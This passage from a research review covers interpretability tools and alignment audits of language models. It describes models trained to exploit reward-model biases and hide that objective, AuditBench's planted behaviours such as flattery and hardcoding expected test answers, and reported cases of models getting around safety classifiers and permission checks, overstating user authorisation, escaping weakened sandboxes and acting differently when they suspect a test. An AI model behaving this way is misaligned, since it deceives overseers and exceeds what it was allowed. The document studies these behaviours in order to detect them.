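The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan correctly predicted an increase but missed almost all of its size, and the forecast for New York predicted a change in the wrong direction.

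In the New York case, the researchers found with the logit lens that the biased data made the words "New York City" more probable in the model's activations than ordinary data did. But training on ordinary data also made New York less popular, with only 0.8% of answers naming it. The biased data may have pushed the model toward New York while other effects of training, which a forecast from m misses, pushed it much further away.

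The accuracy of the successful forecasts is also uncertain, because the researchers tried steering strengths from 0 to 8 and kept the one that gave the best result. A developer making a real forecast would have to choose the strength without knowing the outcome. In one test of the Reagan forecast, using 128 training examples, the rate varied with the strength, from 18.2% at 1 to 20.0% at 2 and 11.6% at 3, where the output began to break down.

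MDF is much faster than training, taking 449 seconds instead of 2,519 for the panda data. It could help researchers decide which datasets to examine more closely, provided that someone sets the strength beforehand and measures how often it raises false alarms.

### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

A persona is a way of behaving, whereas a value should also determine which outcomes a model prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences by repeatedly asking 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model seems to prefer it, using a formula that allows for inconsistent answers:

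P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1.0, the other outcome has an average of 0.2, and both variances are 0.32, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The utilities also predicted some answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. In answer to these questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

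Linear probes could decode these utilities from the activations for each outcome's description, and in larger models the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Unlike a harm probe, a utility probe is trained on data from the model's own choices, but its accuracy is evidence only that the utilities are decodable. Larger models also had increasingly similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. A probe could therefore be accurate because it detects how desirable people generally consider an outcome. A harder test would be whether the probe predicts the choices on which a model disagrees with other models, and whether steering along the probe's direction changes those choices.

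#### One ordering or several

Fitting a single utility to each outcome assumes that the model has one ranking and that any inconsistency is noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a model may instead switch between several consistent rankings. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time:

A > B > C

B > C > A

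C > A > B

It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The combined choices form a cycle even though every ranking is consistent.

Researchers tested seven open models on four sets of 50 items, varying the wording, order and labels of the options. In one set, the models chose whom to sacrifice to a runaway car. gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers found more inconsistency than a single ranking with random noise could explain, and a mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

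Their main test assumes the noise is the same for every item. The formula in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, so it can fail that test while still describing a single ranking. But it cannot produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, because it always gives the outcome with the higher average a probability above one half.

Several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. Some models also appeared to have more than four rankings when asked which isotope has the longer half-life or which city has more people. Those questions have correct answers, so the different rankings could come from different ways of guessing. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave *as if* they had several rankings, not that anyone has found them in the activations. But if they are right, a probe for a model's utilities would measure an average that may not match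 any particular reply.

#### Preferences that do not motivate

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that utilities fitted to a model's choices can accurately predict its other choices without predicting the rest of its behavior. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If a model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

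If the utilities worked as goals, the models should have written better when a high-ranked outcome was at stake. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect.

The models could vary the quality of their work. Urging them to try hard produced the better version in 76.8% of comparisons, and offering to fund a harmful cause made their work worse than offering nothing. The null result is therefore hard to attribute to the judges or the tasks. It may instead have occurred because the differences between outcomes were too small to matter, since many outcomes at both ends of the ranking involved saving lives.

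On Stalnaker's account, wanting an outcome involves being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about, and writing a better essay was one such way. These utilities look more like dispositions to answer preference questions in certain ways, though they may extend to closely related behavior. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues found models' preferences reflected in their donation advice and refusals, but found mixed or no effects on task performance. A probe that read the utilities perfectly would predict behavior no better than the utilities themselves do.

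### Directions that come from the content of a text

Some studies of moral concepts do not measure preferences. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on OLMo models that had not been through chat training. Each probe learned to distinguish sentences about one moral concern, such as care, fairness or loyalty, from similar neutral sentences. The six probe directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six nonmoral concepts such as tense and topic. The component they share might represent morality, or only the emotional charge that moral sentences tend to have.

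He also trained probes on dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, about 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of the directions for its two concerns, compared with 4% for unrelated pairs. The two concerns usually contributed about equally, which he takes to mean that the model represents the conflict but hasn't resolved it. But the probes learned only to tell dilemmas from neutral text. A model that always favored care over authority would still have to represent both concerns to understand the story, so equal contributions are weak evidence of which side it would take.

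Models with opposite values can have the same map of moral concepts. In the formula d(4a − 2), a model that prevents harm and one that causes it could have the same *a*, and so the same map. Reblitz-Richardson removed and added the directions, and this changed the text, but he calls the evidence preliminary because he did not compare these directions with random ones.

A probe that classifies the content of an input is easily mistaken for one that predicts the model's behavior. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) train a probe on harmful and benign samples and describe its output as the probability that an input will elicit a harmful response. For one set of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses 0.33% of the time before fine-tuning on harmful data and 96.92% afterward, so a score that depended only on the request could not predict both rates.

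The probe works well for its intended purpose, which is to identify risky training examples and keep the model closer to its original behavior on them. With this method, the rate after fine-tuning was only 3.67%. Whether an example is risky depends mainly on its content, so a direction that represents content is suitable.

The persona experiments support stronger conclusions about behavior because they combined three kinds of evidence. The researchers chose directions based on what the models wrote or how training changed the models, showed that steering altered the behavior, and found effects on questions or models they had not used to find the direction. Leaving out any one of these weakens the inference. The fitted utilities came from behavior and predicted new choices, but they failed to predict effort. MDF intervenes on the model, but its direction comes from reading the training data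 and carries no information about how the model will respond to training on that data.

Starting from behavior also requires knowing which behavior to look for. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI note that they already knew about emergent misalignment, could elicit it easily with a fixed set of questions, and were comparing models before and after a brief period of training. They could find suspicious features without the questions, but they used the questions to test which features caused the misbehavior and do not know how well that step would work without them.

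## Audits of models for hidden behaviors and objectives

In an alignment audit, researchers investigate a model for hidden or unintended behaviors or objectives. Unlike researchers who study emergent misalignment, auditors usually don't know what to look for, or whether there is anything to find. This makes audits hard to evaluate, because an auditor who reports nothing may have missed something. A common solution is to put something in the model for auditors to find, as with the secret-keeping models. One group of researchers trains a model to have a particular hidden objective, and another group investigates it without knowing the objective.

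In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran an exercise of this kind with four teams of people. Later that year, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released an open version of the model so that others could test auditing methods on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

### A model trained to exploit reward models

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores replies in place of human judges. If the reward model has a bias, the chat model can raise its score by catering to it, whether or not this helps the user. The planted objective is to exploit such biases and hide the exploitation.

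The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B in three stages. In the first, the model learned from invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models and attributed their discovery to an Oxford study. For example, according to these documents, reward models prefer recipes that include chocolate and penalize replies that tell a sick user to see a doctor.

The second stage taught the model to act on the biases. For each prompt, the researchers sampled six replies, four of them with an instruction to maximize the reward model's score. They counted how many of the relevant biases each reply exploited, then trained the model to prefer the two replies with the highest counts over the two with the lowest.

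In the third stage, Anthropic's Claude invented conversations that might get the model to confess its objective, and the researchers trained the model to prefer replies that hid it. Before this stage, when a user asked why the model had given a figure both as a percentage and as odds, the model attributed this to a bias in reward models. Afterward, it answered that it found the format helpful. Confession rates fell to nearly zero, even when Claude already had information about the biases or wrote the start of the model's reply.

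Two other techniques also failed. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in the other it completes a sentence about why "the assistant" behaves strangely. On the model in the original exercise, the first had revealed something in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%.

### Is it an objective or a set of habits?

The researchers tested whether the model had learned dozens of separate habits, such as one for recipes and another for medical questions, with no objective connecting them. They left five of the biases out of the second stage and wrote 100 prompts for each in which the bias clearly applied. The second stage made the model exploit these five more often, as well as the biases it had practiced. Practicing some biases therefore changed how the model acted on others it had only read about, so the habits were not entirely separate.

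When the researchers trained the model to copy high-scoring replies instead of comparing pairs, it exploited the practiced biases more but the other five less than it had after reading the documents. They suspect that their filter let through some replies where the model could have exploited one of the five but did not. Copying such replies teaches the model not to exploit that bias. Comparing pairs avoids this problem because usually neither reply exploits the bias, so learning to prefer one over the other does not discourage it.

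Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has internalized an objective. But the documents also described the five held-out biases, so the result also fits a narrower disposition: acting on whatever preferences those documents attribute to reward models. A model with the objective of getting high scores should also exploit preferences it learns about in other ways.

The researchers tested this by showing the model several news articles and asking about one of them. A different article described a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and attributed it either to a reward model or to somebody else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer. A model that aims at reward should adopt the preference more often when the article attributes it to a reward model. Training increased this difference only slightly in Llama, with largely overlapping confidence intervals.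 In a version based on Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, training increased it by 11 percentage points.

The evidence for a general objective is therefore much weaker for Llama than for Haiku, although the researchers trained both models to have one. They still have to find out what each model learned from that training.

### What feature 30277 might represent

Because questioning the model no longer worked, the researchers examined its activations with an SAE. The company Goodfire had trained this SAE on the original Llama, which had not been trained on the documents. For each prompt in the second-stage data, the researchers recorded which features were active on the word "assistant" in the chat template, just before the reply. They examined the 20 features with the highest total activation and singled out feature 30277.

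This feature is active in the trained model's replies where the model exploits a bias, such as when it puts a country's population in parentheses, writes that July has "31.0 days", recommends a film or encourages the user to vote. It is also active in the training documents where they mention the Oxford study or describe a bias. The model's bias-exploiting behaviors have little in common on the surface, so the researchers infer that it learned a shared mechanism for them and connected it with the documents.

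In the original Llama, however, the same feature is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. It is also active on text about machine learning, which may be why training associated it with reward models. The feature could play any of three roles in the trained model.

| Interpretation | Role of the feature | Expected effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | It marks text that resembles the documents | The model still exploits the biases |
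| Shared trigger | It sets off habits that the model learned in training | The model stops exploiting the biases in the documents, but its response to new ones stays the same |
| Objective | It steers the model toward high scores | The model stops exploiting both old biases and new ones described in a prompt |

The researchers observed when the feature was active but did not alter it, so they cannot say which interpretation is right. Its activity on phrases such as "31.0" is ambiguous, because the feature could be responding to a biased phrase the model has already written. Activity on "assistant", before the reply begins, fits a trigger or an objective better, but it could also mean only that the prompt concerns a subject in the documents. The news-article test is a reason to doubt that the feature is an objective, since such a feature would have little to explain if this model has hardly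 any general tendency to pursue reward.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not run an auditing game, so they do not know whether finding the feature would have helped an auditor. They already knew the objective when they picked this feature out of 20. An auditor who didn't know the objective would see a feature associated with chemistry that was active on unnecessary decimals and film recommendations. The auditor could find it an excellent clue or overlook it among the other 19.

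### Comparing tools on 56 models

Results from one model do not show which methods work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 tool configurations on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. These behaviors include flattering the user, subtly favoring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and cheating on impossible coding problems by writing in the answers that the tests expect.

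The researchers trained each behavior into models in two ways. Some models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others were trained on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behavior in a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. All the models play the role of PRISM-4. The researchers then trained the models not to reveal the behavior, using either a milder method, in which the model imitates replies that don't reveal it, or a stronger one that also penalizes replies that do. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviors, two ways of training them and two ways of training concealment.

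In a March 2026 summary of the work, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues reported that models trained on documents initially confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on demonstrations on about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%. The researchers found the 9% rate surprising because it suggests that models can sometimes describe a behavior they learned only from examples.

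The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always converse with the audited model and set that model's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an extra tool. The auditor made ten guesses at the end of each audit, which counted as a success if another model judged that any of them described the hidden behavior. The researchers ran 16 audits for every combination of model and configuration.

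| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Also one of three sampling tools: writing the start of the reply, having the model write the user's messages, or having it continue plain text | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Also one of the same three tools, with a helper model that generates many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Also conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
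| Also replies from the model while steered toward honesty | 22.3% |

Continuing plain text with a helper was the best method, at 58.0%, and it needs no access to the activations. Methods that used only text also often did best in the experiments with secret-keeping models.

Five of the tools are white-box, meaning they read or alter the model's activations: SAE features, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. These tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and received the milder concealment training. For those models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with conversation alone to 46.9% with the white-box tools. One of the five, steering toward honesty, did about 11 percentage points worse than conversation alone, and the other four averaged about 51%.

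The white-box tools made almost no difference for models trained on demonstrations and then given the milder concealment training. After the stronger training, these tools reduced success by an average of 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on demonstrations. In the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 points.

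A model trained on thousands of documents about a behavior may represent that subject strongly even in unrelated conversations, so a white-box tool could be detecting a side effect of the training, as happened with the first Taboo models. The researchers acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning can leave easily readable traces, and that harmful behavior might develop more diffusely in other models. They recommend testing tools on all four of their groups because nobody knows which is most like future models from leading developers.

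### From evidence to a conclusion

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also ran each tool without an auditor and asked another model whether the output contained enough information to identify the hidden behavior. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the audits where the auditor had a tool for making the model continue plain text, it never used the tool. The helper models probably improved results so much because they automatically ran many different prompts and returned all the answers.

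Tools could also distract the auditor. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to misbehavior they did not have, and the auditor pursued these false leads. When given Petri's conversations, the auditor detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without them. But it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 without them. After reading Petri's summaries, the auditor questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of those audits it used the questions to test ideas taken from Petri.

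The hardest step was thinking of the right explanation. For the model that cheats on coding problems, the SAE results included a directly relevant feature, labeled as concerning the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking whether the model hardcoded the expected answers. The auditor also misread evidence in text. Petri's summaries plainly described another model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, and the auditor mistook it for sycophancy.

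The SAE did help to expose a model that is skeptical of AI regulation. Conversation alone identified this behavior in 1 of 16 audits, and adding the SAE raised this to 8. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the auditor asked the model about specific policies until a bias against regulating AI became apparent. But the features had indicated only a subject. They would fit equally well with a model that favors regulation, or one that knows a lot about it. The auditor needed the model's answers to discover which side it took. (Activation oracles did better still, with 14 successes, and two of the tools with helpers had 15.)

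The white-box tools did not help with a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. One likely reason is that most of these tools took their activations from 50 general prompts, in which nobody claimed to work for Anthropic. Having the model write the user's messages revealed the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 audits after the milder concealment training. In these messages, the users said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the auditor the idea of comparing how the model treated employees of different companies.

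A more capable auditor might make better use of all these tools, and the researchers expect that the gap may narrow. But the scoring is generous, because an audit counts as a success if one of ten guesses is correct. When auditing a released model, nobody could tell the auditor which of the ten guesses was right.

### How much a suspicious feature should count

How much an auditor should worry about a suspicious feature depends on how often it appears in models that have nothing to hide, and on how common hidden objectives are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of models have a certain hidden objective. A feature appears in 90% of the models with the objective and 30% of those without it. Out of 1,000 models, the numbers would be:

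| | Feature found | Feature not found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective present | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Objective absent | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

A model with the feature has a 45/330, or about 14%, chance of having the objective. This is nearly triple the original 5%, which may be reason enough to investigate further, but most models with the feature would not have the objective. The chance would exceed one half only if the feature appeared in fewer than about 4.7% of the models without the objective.

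Further evidence can raise the probability if it is independent of what the auditor already has. The auditor starts with odds of 1 to 19 that the model has the hidden objective. The feature is three times as common in models with the objective, so finding it raises the odds to 3 to 19. A second, equally strong piece of independent evidence would raise them to 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%. Running another tool on the same activations would usually add less, because both tools could be responding to the same harmless topic. Altering the feature experimentally or testing a prediction about behavior in a new situation could add more.

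Tests with planted objectives can measure how often a tool finds an objective that is present (the 90% in this example). To estimate how often it reports one that is absent (the 30%), researchers also need to audit models without the objective. *AuditBench* does not provide this second figure for its audits, because every model in it has a hidden behavior. An auditor that must make ten guesses will also make ten about a harmless model. The false confessions under honesty steering suggest that such errors could be common.

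Not finding the feature seems much more informative. In the table, only 5 of the 670 models without the feature have the objective, or 0.7%. But this assumes that 90% of models with the objective have the feature, a figure that would have to be measured on models with planted objectives. If the feature appeared in only 30% of models whose objective had developed in ordinary training, it would be just as common in models without the objective, and not finding it would leave the probability of the objective at 5%.

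A model with no hidden objective can also be unsafe. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) found that a model can look as safe as an ordinary one on behavioral tests and under a fixed probe, yet be much easier to push into harmful behavior by changing its internal state. They call this the "audit gap".

### Internal evidence about released models

Developers auditing a model that they intend to release have no planted answer to check their findings against. Anthropic describes its audits in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes stress tests in unusual and extreme scenarios. A capable model might recognize such a scenario as a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Its activations could show that it suspects a test even if it never says so, which is one reason developers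 examine them.

Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Attribution graphs trace how features influence one another and the output. Anthropic described these methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behavior.

Anthropic also used an SAE on Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card followed in April. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each feature would affect the model's output. These estimates are better evidence than labels that the model uses a feature, but they apply to particular pieces of text and do not confirm the labels. For example, a feature labeled "guilt" could affect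 the output because the model is describing a guilty person.

#### Awareness of doing something wrong

The closest parallel to a chat model that recognizes harm and complies anyway is in Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model. The *System Card* reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the activations indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it was taking them.

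If that reading is right, the model represented the action as forbidden and took it anyway, so teaching it which actions are forbidden would do little good. But the reading does not show whether the model's tendency to complete the task outweighed this representation or the representation had no effect on the action. To find out, auditors would have to strengthen or weaken the representation and count how often the model still takes the action.

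The finding also provides little evidence about whether wrongdoing is itself one of the model's goals. A person can knowingly break a rule either to finish a job or because they enjoy breaking it. Anthropic describes the model's actions as serving the user's goals, which fits the first case better.

#### Awareness of graders and tests

Anthropic looked more closely at a representation it calls grader awareness, which concerns the fact that something will score the model's work. Grader awareness increased during training, differed between groups of coding tasks, and was lower in deployment settings than in training. Steering the model against it changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

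The steering result is evidence that the representation causally affects the model's behavior, at least how it communicates, but it does not show that the model aims for high grades. A student who knows an essay will be marked may explain each step more fully without caring about the mark, perhaps because that is how people write for examiners. As with feature 30277, the representation of grader awareness could encode a topic, trigger certain habits or form part of an objective. One could test for an objective by telling the model something new about what the grader rewards, as in the experiment with news articles, and checking whether steering against grader awareness makes the model less likely to exploit that information.

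Researchers can also use steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested. They find directions that represent this suspicion, suppress them, and run the same tests again. If misbehavior increases, the original tests probably made the model look safer than it is. When Anthropic ran this experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, suppressing the directions affected deception and important omissions slightly more than it had in earlier models, though Anthropic still described the effect as modest.

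A modest effect is moderately reassuring, although the model might still detect the test through another representation that the steering doesn't remove. Steering with random vectors of the same size would be a useful control, as in other steering experiments.

#### How much weight Anthropic gives to these readings

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes the analysis of activations under the reliability of the alignment assessment, as a check on how far to trust the behavioral tests. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a finding from their activations.

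Anthropic based its main claim about the model's aims on behavior as well. Its monitoring found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Together with a few cases in which the model started other agents without permission checks, these made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to complete the user's task and was not pursuing a goal of its own. But the model was among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at carrying out covert side tasks. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, evidence from activations becomes more valuable, because the model's text may reveal less.

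By November, Anthropic was scoring whether an internal state appeared to affect what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score from 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more requires a connection to a concrete choice or action. For awareness of being tested, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

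This scale distinguishes between a concept that can be decoded and one that the model uses. However, the judge infers this use from the readings and the transcript, so a high score can't replace an experiment that alters the model's internal state. A plausible explanation of a choice could earn a 6 even if the model would have made the same choice without the suspicion.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, in either size or direction. The objection matters because the 43% has no clear meaning for safety without such an estimate. Suspicion might lead a model to refuse a harmful task that it would otherwise have carried out. It might also lead a model to take a risk because it believes that nothing is real. Anthropic's own guidance for Claude encourages it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested,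 and a model that did so could be highly aware of tests without making their results misleading.

This uncertainty affects how to interpret an apparent improvement. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping the sandbox. The table combines these results with the scores for awareness of being tested.

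| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files outside the sandbox | Audit transcripts with a score of at least 6 for awareness of being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Mythos 5.2 might have stayed inside the sandbox more often than Mythos 5.1 because it was more disposed to respect limits, or because it more often suspected a test. Opus 5.5 left the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5.1, although their awareness scores were almost the same, so a large improvement is possible without a matching rise in awareness. It is therefore plausible that Mythos 5.2 also improved for reasons other than suspecting a test. The comparison is indirect, because the awareness scores come from a different set of tests, and a model could find a weakened sandbox easier or harder to recognize than an audit.

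Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks the new models' frequent suspicion makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. Anthropic therefore combines interpretability research with monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, and testing by outside organizations.
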